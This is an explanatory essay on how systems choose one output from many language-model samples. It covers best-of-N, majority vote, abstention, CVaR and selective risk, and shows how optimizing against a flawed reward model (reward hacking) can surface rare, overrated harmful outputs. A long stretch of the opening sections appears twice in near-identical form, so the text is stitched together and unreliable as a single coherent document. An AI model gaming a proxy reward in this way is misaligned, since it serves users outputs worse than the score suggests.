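# Choosing one answer from many model outputs: selection rules and their risks

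## What a selection rule does and how its risk is measured

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, normally drawing each token at random from a probability distribution. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore produce different outputs, and sometimes one is right and the other wrong. Developers take advantage of this by sampling many outputs for one prompt and using a fixed procedure, called a selection rule, to choose which one the user gets. The outputs it chooses from are called candidates.

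Sampling more outputs makes the pool more likely to contain a good candidate, but also more likely to contain a bad one. An output that a model produces once in a hundred tries will probably be missing from a pool of four but present in a pool of a hundred. A selection rule therefore has to be judged both by how good the output it returns can be and by how often that output is confidently wrong or harmful.

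Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give the problem a standard form. Fix a prompt and draw N responses from the model, each independently of the others. Every response has a true quality, which might be the correctness of a proof or the helpfulness of a chat reply, and nobody running the system knows it. What they have instead is a proxy score from an imperfect reward model, a second model whose job is to estimate quality. The aim is to return a response whose true quality is close to the best possible, and the shortfall is the regret. (Independence here only means that one draw has no influence on the next. All N candidates come from the same model, so they can easily share a misconception.)

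In *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025) define a decision rule as a mapping from the model's distribution over outputs to a single output. In practice, the rule works from N candidates, and the main rules differ in what they compute from them. Best-of-N returns the candidate with the highest proxy score. Self-consistency, commonly called majority vote, returns the most frequent final answer. Minimum Bayes risk selection (MBR) returns the candidate with the highest average similarity to the rest. Abstention adds a cut-off, and when no candidate passes it, the system returns nothing or hands the case to someone else. All these rules rely on quantities that can be informative about true quality but don't measure it directly.

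### A running example

The table below uses invented numbers for one prompt to which a model can give five different outputs.

| Output | What it is | Probability per sample | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Correct | 0.25 | 0.70 | +1 |
| A2 | The same answer as A1, worded differently | 0.24 | 0.75 | +1 |
| B | A common error | 0.40 | 0.60 | −1 |
| C | A rare excellent answer | 0.10 | 0.85 | +2 |
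| D | A rare harmful answer that the scorer overrates | 0.01 | 0.95 | −10 |

Abstaining scores 0. Answering with one random sample scores 0.25 + 0.24 − 0.40 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.19 on average, which is slightly better.

Scores and true values are on different scales, so only their order can be compared. By that standard the scorer is decent, since it ranks the common error below the correct answer and the correct answer below the excellent one. Its one serious mistake is on D, an output that appears once in a hundred samples. An ordinary accuracy check could easily miss this mistake. Huang and colleagues, for instance, measure a reward model's error as the squared gap between score and true reward, averaged over responses sampled from the language model, and in such an average D has a weight of 0.01.

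### Generating a right answer and picking it out

Two things have to go well before a user receives a correct output. At least one candidate must be correct, and the rule must return a correct one. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, call the first property coverage and the second precision. Generation coverage is the share of prompts for which at least one candidate is correct. (The bare word is a nuisance in this literature. Papers on abstention use "coverage" for the share of prompts that a system answers at all, and Huang and colleagues use it for how well the base model's probabilities cover the responses of a better policy.)

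Generation coverage is also what people mean by pass@k, the chance that k samples include a correct one. To estimate it, Brown and colleagues draw N samples per problem, count the correct ones, and compute how often a random subset of size k would miss all of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{N-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

for a problem with c correct samples, averaged over problems. With ten samples of which two are correct, three draws miss both in 56 of the 120 possible subsets, so pass@3 is about 0.53.

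In the running example, a sample is right (A1, A2 or C) with probability 0.59, and four samples include a right one with probability 1 − 0.41⁴, about 97%. Generating a right answer is hardly the difficulty there or on many real benchmarks. Brown and colleagues sampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems, and coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the largest accuracy gain from majority voting or reward models was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

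*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines the generation-verification gap as pass@K minus the selection method's success rate. The gap can't be negative, since no rule can return a correct candidate that the model never produced.

The gap between how often a correct answer is sampled and how often one is selected depends heavily on the task and on the evidence available to the selector. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, reanalysed released logs and found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached coverage of 1.00 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, while the vote levelled off at 0.87. For the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MATH-500, the figures were 0.88 and 0.45. In formal geometry, *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports a correct answer among sixteen samples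 on 68.93% of a hard problem set and a correct selected answer on 37.99%. The gap grew from 22.45 percentage points at eight samples to 30.94 at sixteen. A correct final answer in that comparison can still rest on a bad argument. A blinded critic model rejected most of the correct-answer solutions it audited, and human checkers agreed with all 20 of the verdicts they reviewed.

The gap can also be small. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 nano on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with hidden tests. A single attempt solved 67.0% of tasks, and at least one of eight attempts was correct on 79.0%. Their selector, which filters candidates with a critic and then compares the survivors in pairs, reached 76.4%, capturing 78.3% of the possible gain over a single attempt.

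Their explanation of why selectors differ so much seems logically correct to me, and a small constructed example is enough to show most of it.

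## What a selection rule does and how its risk is measured

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, normally drawing each token at random from a probability distribution. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore give different outputs, and sometimes one is right and the other wrong. Developers exploit this by sampling the model many times on one prompt and using a fixed procedure, called a selection rule, to choose which output the user gets. The outputs it chooses from are called candidates.

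People sample more outputs because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good candidate, but it is also more likely to contain a bad one. An output that a model produces once in a hundred tries will probably be missing from a pool of four and present in a pool of a hundred. Evaluating any selection rule therefore means asking both how good the output it returns can be and how often that output will be confidently wrong or harmful.

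Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give the problem a standard form. Fix a prompt and draw N responses from the model, each independently of the others. Every response has a true quality, which might be the correctness of a proof or the helpfulness of a chat reply, and nobody running the system knows it. What they have instead is a proxy score from an imperfect reward model, a second model whose job is to estimate quality. The aim is to return a response whose true quality is close to the best possible, and the shortfall is the regret. (Independence here only means that one draw has no influence on the next. All N candidates come from the same model, so they can easily share a misconception.)

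*Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) defines a decision rule as a mapping from the model's distribution over outputs to a single output. In practice the rule works from the N candidates, and the main rules differ in what they compute. Best-of-N returns the candidate with the highest proxy score. Self-consistency, or majority vote, returns the most frequent final answer. Minimum Bayes risk selection (MBR) returns the candidate with the highest average similarity to the others. Abstention adds a cut-off, and if no candidate passes it, the system returns nothing or hands the case to someone else. Each of these quantities can be informative about true quality without being equal to it.

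### A running example

The table below uses invented numbers for one prompt to which a model can give five different outputs.

| Output | What it is | Probability per sample | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Correct | 0.25 | 0.70 | +1 |
| A2 | The same answer as A1, worded differently | 0.24 | 0.75 | +1 |
| B | A common error | 0.40 | 0.60 | −1 |
| C | A rare excellent answer | 0.10 | 0.85 | +2 |
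| D | A rare harmful answer that the scorer overrates | 0.01 | 0.95 | −10 |

Abstaining is worth 0. One random sample is worth 0.25 + 0.24 − 0.40 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.19 on average, so answering with a random sample is slightly better than abstaining.

Scores and true values are on different scales, so only their order can be compared. By that standard the scorer is decent, since it ranks the common error below the correct answer and the correct answer below the excellent one. Its one serious mistake is on D, which appears once in a hundred samples, so an ordinary accuracy check could easily miss it. Huang and colleagues, for instance, measure a reward model's error as the squared gap between score and true reward, averaged over responses drawn from the base model, and D has a weight of 0.01 in such an average.

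### Generating a right answer and picking it out

Two things have to go well before a user receives a correct output. At least one candidate must be correct, and the rule must return a correct one. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, call the first property coverage and the second precision. Generation coverage is the share of prompts for which at least one candidate is correct. (The bare word "coverage" is a nuisance in this literature. Papers on abstention use it for the share of prompts that a system answers at all, and Huang and colleagues use it for how well the base model's probabilities cover the responses of a better policy.)

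Another name for generation coverage is pass@k, the chance that k samples include a correct one. To estimate it, Brown and colleagues draw N samples per problem, count the correct ones, and compute how often a random subset of size k would miss all of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{N-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

for a problem with c correct samples, averaged over problems. With ten samples of which two are correct, three draws miss both in 56 of the 120 possible subsets, so pass@3 is about 0.53.

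In the running example, a sample is right (A1, A2 or C) with probability 0.59, and four samples include at least one right answer with probability 1 − 0.41⁴, about 97%. The harder step is selecting a right answer from the samples, as it is on some real benchmarks. When Brown and colleagues sampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems, coverage (the share of problems with at least one right sample) rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy with majority voting or reward models was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

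In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) define the generation-verification gap as pass@K minus the selection method's success rate. The gap can't be negative, since no rule can select a correct candidate that the model never produced.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the task and on the evidence available to the selector. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, reanalysed released logs and found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached coverage of 1.00 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, while the vote levelled off at 0.87. For the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MATH-500, the figures were 0.88 and 0.45. In formal geometry, *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports a correct answer among sixteen samples on 68.93% of a hard problem set and a correct selected answer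 on 37.99%, a gap of 30.94 percentage points, compared with 22.45 at eight samples. "Correct" here refers to the final answer, which can come with a bad argument. In an audit, a blinded critic model rejected most of the solutions with correct answers, and a human check agreed with all 20 of the verdicts it covered.

The gap can also be small. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 nano on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with hidden tests. A single attempt solved 67.0% of tasks, and for 79.0% of tasks at least one of eight attempts was correct. Their selector, which filters candidates with a critic and then compares the survivors in pairs, reached 76.4%, or 78.3% of the possible gain over a single attempt.

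A small construction in the same paper shows why extra samples alone can't close the gap. All but one of M possible actions are sound, and the unsound one is hidden. When M is large, a model that proposes actions uniformly will nearly always propose a sound one. But a selector with no information about the hidden action has no basis for preferring one candidate to another, however many it compares. More evidence helps the selector. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues gave it more of the surrounding code repository while keeping a pool of Qwen3.6-27B patches fixed, the share of the available gain it recovered rose from 24% to 40%.

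### The parts of a risk profile

A single accuracy figure leaves out most of what a user of a selection rule would want to know. A fuller description starts with mean quality, the average true value of the returned output. In the example, returning one random sample gives a mean quality of 0.19.

It is best read alongside the best attainable quality, the average that a selector would get if it always picked the best answer in the same pool. With four candidates, this average is about 1.29, because C is present only a third of the time. With sixteen, it is about 1.81, and it approaches 2 as the pool grows. A real rule reaches these values only by luck or with a perfect checker, but they show how much of a poor result is due to the rule.

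One random sample has a 0.41 chance of being wrong (B or D) and a 0.01 chance of being harmful (D). The two are worth measuring separately because D accounts for about 2% of the errors but a fifth of the damage. D lowers the mean by 0.10, compared with 0.40 for B. A rule that halved the error rate but returned D slightly more often could easily leave its users worse off.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) summarises the bad end of the distribution in one number. It comes from finance. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) defines it for the loss on a portfolio and a probability level β. The value at risk is the lowest amount that the loss will not exceed with probability β, and CVaR is the expected loss given that the loss is at least that amount. With β at 0.95, CVaR is the average loss over the worst 5% of cases. For true quality, where higher is better,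 the sign is reversed and the average is taken over the lowest outcomes.

Rockafellar and Uryasev assume a continuous distribution and leave the other case to a later paper. The running example is discrete, which takes a little care. For one random sample, the worst 5% of cases consists of all of D (1%) and a slice of B (4%), so the CVaR is

$$\frac{0.01 \times (-10) + 0.04 \times (-1)}{0.05} = -2.8.$$

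A CVaR figure is meaningless without the fraction of worst cases it averages over. Over the worst 1%, the CVaR is −10. The value at risk at this level is a loss of 1, which is exactly the loss from B, so an average over every case with a loss of at least 1 would include all of B. That average is about −1.22, and it describes the worst 41% of cases.

Two more measures apply when a system may decline to answer. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes such a system as two functions, one that produces an answer and one that decides whether to give it. It credits this framework to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010). The answer rate is the share of prompts that get an answer, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If a system answers 60 of 100 prompts and gets 6 of those 60 wrong, its answer rate is 60%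 and its selective risk is 10%.

Neither number is very informative alone. A system can reduce its selective risk to zero by answering one easy question correctly and refusing the rest. If it refuses everything, the risk is undefined because the formula divides by zero, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out. Selective risk measured as a plain error rate also counts B and D equally. Evaluators must also decide how to score an abstention. Sunkaraneni and colleagues let their critic reject every candidate, but they score that outcome as a failure, the same as a wrong patch. In the running example, an abstention scores 0 and a common error scores −1, so a system scores higher by abstaining than by answering B.

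### Confidently wrong

An output is confidently wrong when it is wrong but the system's own evidence strongly supports it. That evidence can be a high proxy score or high agreement among the candidates, and the two have different causes.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that a scorer can give its highest scores to wrong answers even if it scores them lower on average, provided their scores are spread widely enough. Suppose correct answers score 0.70 on average with a standard deviation of 0.05, and wrong answers score 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Three standard deviations above the mean, a correct answer scores 0.85 and a wrong one scores 0.95. Output D is an error of this kind.

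High agreement on a wrong answer comes from a misconception that the model repeats. In the example, the model gives answer B 40% of the time, so a larger pool only brings B's observed share closer to 40%. Bay and Yearick note that when the most common answer to a prompt is wrong, further sampling makes its lead more secure. The count becomes a more reliable measure of what the model tends to output, but not of whether that output is correct.

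### Many draws on one prompt, or many prompts

"A 1% chance of harm" can describe two different systems. One always gives a harmful output on 1% of prompts and never does on the others. The other has a 1% chance of harm on every prompt. An evaluation that draws one output per prompt can't distinguish them.

With sixteen candidates per prompt, the first system still has harmful candidates on 1% of prompts, while the second has at least one on about 15% (1 − 0.99¹⁶). The selection rule then determines whether any of these candidates reach a user.

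Real models appear to have a good deal of the second kind of risk. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent the same harmful requests many times to five safety-tuned open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Phi and Olmo families. Many requests that got a safe reply on a single try got at least one harmful reply when repeated enough times. The models were fairly small, the largest being Phi-4, and an automated judge decided which replies were harmful, so the rates may not carry over to frontier systems.

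CVaR is ambiguous in the same way, because "the worst 5%" can mean the worst 5% of responses, prompts or runs. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests having people score a set of responses to each prompt and averaging the worst scores, which measures risk within one prompt. *SHARP* (2026) measures tail risk across prompts, and finds models with similar average risk but substantially different tails. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) measures tail risk across whole runs of a language-model workflow. Each run requires several model calls, and the evaluation budget often limits how well anyone can measure rare severe failures.

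The choice also decides where an evaluator should spend samples. Two attempts on the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, simply because the problem is easy or hard. If ρ is the correlation between them, Bay and Yearick calculate, n attempts per problem carry as much information about average accuracy as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, and this can never exceed 1/ρ. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct on GSM8K and MATH they estimate ρ at between 0.41 and 0.61, so ten thousand attempts at a problem are worth about two. An evaluator who wants the error rate over a population of prompts should therefore buy more prompts. The chance of a one-in-a-thousand harmful output on a particular prompt is a different quantity, and estimating it by plain sampling takes thousands of draws on that prompt.

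## Taking the highest-scoring candidate

Best-of-N uses a proxy score in the most direct way, by trusting it completely and returning the highest-scoring of N candidates. It needs no extra training or access to the model's internals, only enough computing power to generate and score N candidates. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as simple, popular and well-performing, and notes that the developers of Llama 2 also used the outputs it selected as training data.

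How often the rule returns a particular output depends only on that output's place in the scorer's ranking. Output y wins when every candidate scores at or below y and at least one of them is y itself. Let F(y) be the probability that a single sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two outputs share a score, Beirami and colleagues show that

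$$P(\text{return } y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N.$$

In the running example, the order from lowest score to highest is B, A1, A2, C, D. A single sample scores no higher than C with probability 0.99 and lower than C with probability 0.89, so the rule returns C with probability 0.99^N − 0.89^N. It returns D whenever the pool contains at least one D, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N.

| N | Mean proxy score of the winner | Chance of returning D | Chance of returning B or D | Mean true value |
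|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.0% | 41.0% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 3.9% | 6.5% | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 9.6% | 9.6% | 0.54 |
| 30 | 0.87 | 26.0% | 26.0% | −1.15 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 63.4% | 63.4% | −5.61 |

In this example, the mean is highest at N = 4, and much higher than with one candidate. The rule returns the common error B only when all four draws are B, so B nearly disappears. But going from one candidate to four almost quadruples the chance of D, and the CVaR over the worst 5% of cases drops from −2.8 to about −8.1.

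Beyond four candidates, avoiding B adds little further benefit, and D has the larger effect. With sixteen candidates, a perfect selector would average 1.81, while best-of-N averages 0.06. With seventeen or more, returning nothing would be better than using best-of-N. The winner's proxy score keeps rising as candidates are added, so a developer who monitored only that score would see steady improvement.

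### Why the winner's score is too high

The winner's score would overstate its quality even if the scorer had no blind spot like D. Suppose ten candidates are equally good, and the scorer gives each one its true quality plus normally distributed noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the ten exceeds the true quality by about 0.15 on average, because the candidate with the highest noise wins. With a hundred candidates, the average excess rises to about 0.25.

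James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect in decision analysis in 2006 and named it the optimizer's curse. If someone estimates the value of many options without bias and picks the one with the highest estimate, they should expect it to turn out worse than estimated.

Real candidates do differ in quality, so part of a high score is usually deserved. If quality has variance τ² across candidates and the noise has variance σ², both normal, and we measure scores from their mean, then a candidate with score s has an expected quality of

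$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

With both variances equal to 1, the highest-scoring of ten candidates has an average score of about 2.18 and an average quality of 1.09. For a hundred candidates, the figures are 3.55 and 1.77. Only half of the apparent gain is real at any N, but true quality still rises as N grows.

So the optimizer's curse explains why the chosen output tends to be worse than its score suggests, but it doesn't by itself explain the decline in the table. Quality falls as N grows only if the highest-scoring outputs are worse on average than those just below them. D has this property, but Gaussian noise with the same spread for every candidate doesn't produce it, however large the noise.

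### How far selection moves the output distribution

Papers on best-of-N often describe the strength of selection by a distance instead of by N. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of returned outputs, π_N, and the model's own distribution, π_ref:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_N}\left[\log \frac{\pi_N(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

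Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far selection moves the model's output distribution. It is the average, over the outputs users get, of the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made each one. Reinforcement learning against a reward model also moves the output distribution, so researchers can plot both methods on the same axis.

Many papers state the divergence of best-of-N as log N − (N−1)/N, with natural logarithms. The formula comes from replacing each candidate's score with its rank, a number u spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of N such numbers has density N·u^(N−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives log N + (N−1)·E[log u]. Here E[log u] is −1/N, which gives the formula.

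Beirami and colleagues showed that this expression is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. However many samples we draw, selection can at most double the probability of the better output, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. The formula gives 3.6 at N = 100 and grows without limit. It is accurate when every output is so improbable that the pool is unlikely to contain the same one twice, which can easily be true of long free-form answers but not of multiple-choice letters. If no output has probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2N(N−1)δ. In the running example the true divergence is 0.59 at N = 4 (the formula gives 0.64) and 3.11 at N = 100 (the formula gives 3.62).

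Rare harmful outputs can become much more likely even when the divergence is small. At N = 4 the divergence is only 0.59, but D is 3.9 times as likely as before. That is close to the maximum, since best-of-N can multiply the probability of any output by at most N. Rare outputs with top scores come closest to this limit.

### Measurements of the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring true quality with human raters would have taken a very large number of labels, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of the humans. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's preferences, selected outputs by proxy score, and scored the selected outputs with the gold model. Gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off or declined.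 They called the decline overoptimization.

Two of their comparisons are useful here. Per unit of divergence, reinforcement learning was slower than best-of-N both to improve and to overoptimize, but the relation between proxy score and gold score was similar for the two methods. And larger policy models gained less from selection while showing very similar amounts of overoptimization, so Gao and colleagues give no reason to expect that a better generator makes a flawed scorer safe. (The gold model is itself a learned scorer. Any fault that it shares with the proxy is invisible in a setup like this.)

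The amount of preference data behind the proxy matters too, and the 2022 study had no clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, each possible response has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a selector learns about these rewards only through M pairwise comparisons. Two separate ceilings then apply to the gain over the original model:

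$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The ceiling in K holds because a distribution that has moved only a little from the original can't put much weight on exceptional responses. The ceiling in M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the selector knows nothing about any others. The best of m normal draws exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log m), which is where the logarithm comes from.

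Once K matches the logarithm of the amount of preference data, the upper bound on the gain stops rising, and Aouad and colleagues warn that further selection risks overoptimization. They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons of responses to 1,000 prompts, and report fits with R² between 97% and 99%. The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly, so under this law each further gain from selection requires many times more preference data than the one before.

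### A bound with two competing terms

Huang and colleagues ask how far best-of-N can fall short of a better policy, given the scorer's average squared error ε². They also need a measure of how hard the good responses are to find. For this they take a comparison policy π*, any distribution over responses that one would like to match, and define the coverage coefficient

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

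A large coefficient means the base model seldom produces what the comparison policy returns. If the comparison policy always returns C, the rare excellent answer in the running example, the coefficient is 1/0.10 = 10. If it returns the three right outputs in their original proportions, the coefficient is 1/0.59, or about 1.7.

With true rewards between 0 and R_max, the regret of best-of-N satisfies, up to a constant factor,

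$$\text{regret} \;\lesssim\; R_{\max}\,\frac{C\,\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} \;+\; \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2},$$

provided that N is at least a constant multiple of C·log(R_max/ε). The part that falls as 1/N covers the risk that the pool contains nothing as good as what the comparison policy would return. The part that grows as √N covers the risk that the scorer picks the wrong candidate, and a short argument shows where it comes from. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of any output by at most N, so it multiplies the average squared error by at most N as well. The typical error on a returned output is therefore at most √(Nε²), even though the typical error on an ordinary sample is only ε.

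With constants and logarithms dropped, R_max set to 1, a coefficient C of 10 and a root-mean-square error ε of 0.01, the sum of the two parts is 10/N + 0.01√N. It is 1.03 at N = 10, falls to a minimum of about 0.19 near N = 159, and rises to 0.33 at N = 1,000 and 1.00 at N = 10,000. The minimum is at N = (2C/ε)^(2/3), so a more accurate scorer justifies a larger pool, as does a task where good answers are rare. This formula doesn't give a recommended pool size, because the missing constants would shift the minimum.

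On a scale from 0 to 1, a scorer can have a root-mean-square error of 0.01 because it is off by 0.01 on every response, or because it overrates one response in ten thousand by a full point and is exactly right on the rest. Selection can do hardly any damage in the first case. In the second, best-of-10,000 has about a 63% chance of drawing the overrated response, and will return it if it gets the top score. Both scorers have the same root-mean-square error, so a bound based on that error has to allow for the worst arrangement of errors.

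Huang and colleagues construct cases with a small coverage coefficient in which the regret of best-of-N grows as √(Nε²), up to logarithmic factors, so the growth in N is real and not only a weakness of the proof. They also show that for any N there are cases in which the regret is at least about ε^(2/3), again up to logarithmic factors, so no choice of N can guarantee a better rate.

Huang and colleagues prove that no selection algorithm can guarantee a regret below a quarter of √(Cε²). This floor shrinks in proportion to ε, which for small errors is much faster than the best-of-N bound's ε^(2/3). With the illustrative numbers above, √(Cε²) is 0.03, while the best-of-N bound is at best 0.19. The difference arises because a developer needs a large N to find good responses but a small N to avoid exploiting the scorer's errors. Huang and colleagues offer a more cautious rule that handles these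 two needs separately and reaches the floor up to a constant factor.

Best-of-N reaches the floor, up to a logarithmic factor, when no single response is much more likely under the comparison policy than under the base model. The main example is tasks where each response is either right or wrong. For these tasks, the natural comparison policy returns only correct responses, in the same proportions as the base model, so it raises the probability of each one by the same factor. Best-of-N is then close to optimal if N is well chosen, although too large an N can still ruin its performance.

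### What happened on grade-school mathematics

Experiments in the same paper show how much the results of best-of-N depend on the scorer. Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 responses to each problem in the GSM8K test set with several small open-weight models, then repeatedly drew pools of N from them. The table gives the relative change in accuracy, compared with a single sample, when best-of-N chose from 8,192 candidates.

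| Model generating the answers | OASST scorer (1.4B) | GEMMA-RM scorer (2B) | LLAMA-RM scorer (3B) | ARMO-RM scorer (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.61% | +4.10% | +12.12% | +13.12% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.06% | +1.19% | +5.71% | +5.87% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.10% | +22.46% | +58.31% | +63.69% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.35% | +11.45% | +27.43% | +30.49% |

With the weakest scorer, all four models were less accurate than if the system had returned a random sample, despite using more than eight thousand times as much compute for generation. As usual, accuracy rose at small N and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With the strongest scorer, the same candidate pools produced large gains.

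Huang and colleagues' plot of response scores for one GSM8K problem suggests why. Among the responses from Gemma-2-2B, the highest-scoring correct response under ARMO-RM outscored every incorrect one. For a problem like that, a larger pool makes it increasingly certain that the selected answer is correct, even if the scorer misjudges many ordinary responses. The plot covers only one problem, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is. All of the generators had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the scorers were mostly smaller than the reward models a large developer could train today. The results are good evidence that scorer quality can reverse the effect of a large pool, but they give little indication of where the reversal would occur in a frontier system.

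### Judging by win-rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge best-of-N more favourably than the earlier analysis, which Block also co-wrote. They object to both quantities that analysis relies on, squared error and average true reward. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not which response best-of-N picks, so squared error measures something the rule doesn't use. Developers mostly train reward models on comparisons between pairs of responses, and if nobody ever observes a numerical true reward, it is unclear what its average would mean.

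They measure success by win-rate instead, comparing a response chosen by the selection rule with one drawn from the base model. The rule gets 1 point if its response is truly better, half a point for a tie, and 0 if it is worse, and the win-rate is the average. They also judge the scorer on pairs of responses. Its pairwise error, ε_pw, is how much it disagrees with the true verdict, on average, about two random responses from the base model. A reversed verdict counts as 1, and a false or missed tie counts as one half.

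The remaining ingredient is a measure of how much of the comparison policy lies out of reach. For a number M,

$$\mathcal{E}_M = \sum_y \max\{\pi^*(y) - M\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y),\ 0\}$$

adds up the probability that the comparison policy gives to responses beyond M times their probability in the base model. For the policy that always returns C in the running example, it is 0.6 at M = 4 and reaches 0 at M = 10.

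The resulting bound on the shortfall in win-rate again has two parts. One is roughly N·ε_pw, up to a logarithmic factor, and reflects the scorer's mistakes. The other is 𝓔_M, with M slightly smaller than N, and reflects good responses that the pool may lack. Sriraman and Block prove that every selection algorithm has cases where the shortfall is at least about the minimum of M·ε_pw + 𝓔_M over all M. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N matches this lower bound up to a logarithmic factor, so by this standard no other rule can offer a substantially better guarantee. Too large an N still leads to reward hacking, and they propose a variant to prevent it.

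### Why both results hold

The two papers are consistent because the cases that hurt best-of-N in the earlier one have little effect on a win-rate. Those cases involve responses with a tiny probability and a large difference in value. Such a response affects the mean in proportion to its probability times the size of that difference, but it affects the win-rate only in proportion to its probability, since a response can lose at most one point per comparison, however bad it is.

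In the running example, best-of-4 has a mean true value of 0.85 and a win-rate of 72% against a single random sample. Changing the value of D from −10 to −1,000 lowers the mean to about −38 but leaves the win-rate at 72%.

Sriraman and Block prove a general version of the same point. For any selection algorithm, they construct cases in which both the pairwise error and the out-of-reach probability 𝓔_M are as small as one likes, while the shortfall in mean reward is as large as one likes. Their scorer gives the same top score to a group of responses, a few of which are in fact worthless. The algorithm can't tell these apart from the others, so it sometimes returns one. Stretching the scale of the true reward then makes each such mistake arbitrarily expensive and changes no pairwise comparison. (The construction allows unbounded rewards. With a fixed maximum, the loss would have a maximum as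 well.)

The two papers agree when every response is either right or wrong. In that case, the win-rate is one half plus half the improvement in accuracy, so a rule that maximises one also maximises the other. According to both papers, tuned best-of-N is close to optimal for such tasks. They disagree about open-ended outputs, where one response can be a hundred times worse than another.

### What a win-rate hides

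Tuning N by win-rate can produce a more dangerous system than tuning it by mean value. In the running example, the win-rate peaks at 77% at N = 12, where the system returns the harmful output D on 11.4% of runs, compared with 3.9% at N = 4, where the mean peaks. At N = 30 the win-rate is still 70%, which would look like a clear success in an evaluation, but a quarter of the outputs are harmful and the mean value is −1.15.

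The pairwise error is just as uninformative about D. For the example's scorer, it is about 0.08. Three-quarters of that comes from the scorer preferring A2 to A1, which are the same answer in different words, and the remaining 0.02 comes from D. A developer could therefore reduce the error most by removing a harmless preference about wording.

I think the case for win-rates is good where quality is a matter of preference, such as when a user wants the better of two poems or two summaries. Nobody can say that one poem is worth exactly 1.7 times another, so comparisons are the only data there is. The case is much weaker where outputs have consequences outside the conversation. If an agent deletes a customer's database, the size of the loss matters much more than the fact that another response would have been preferable.

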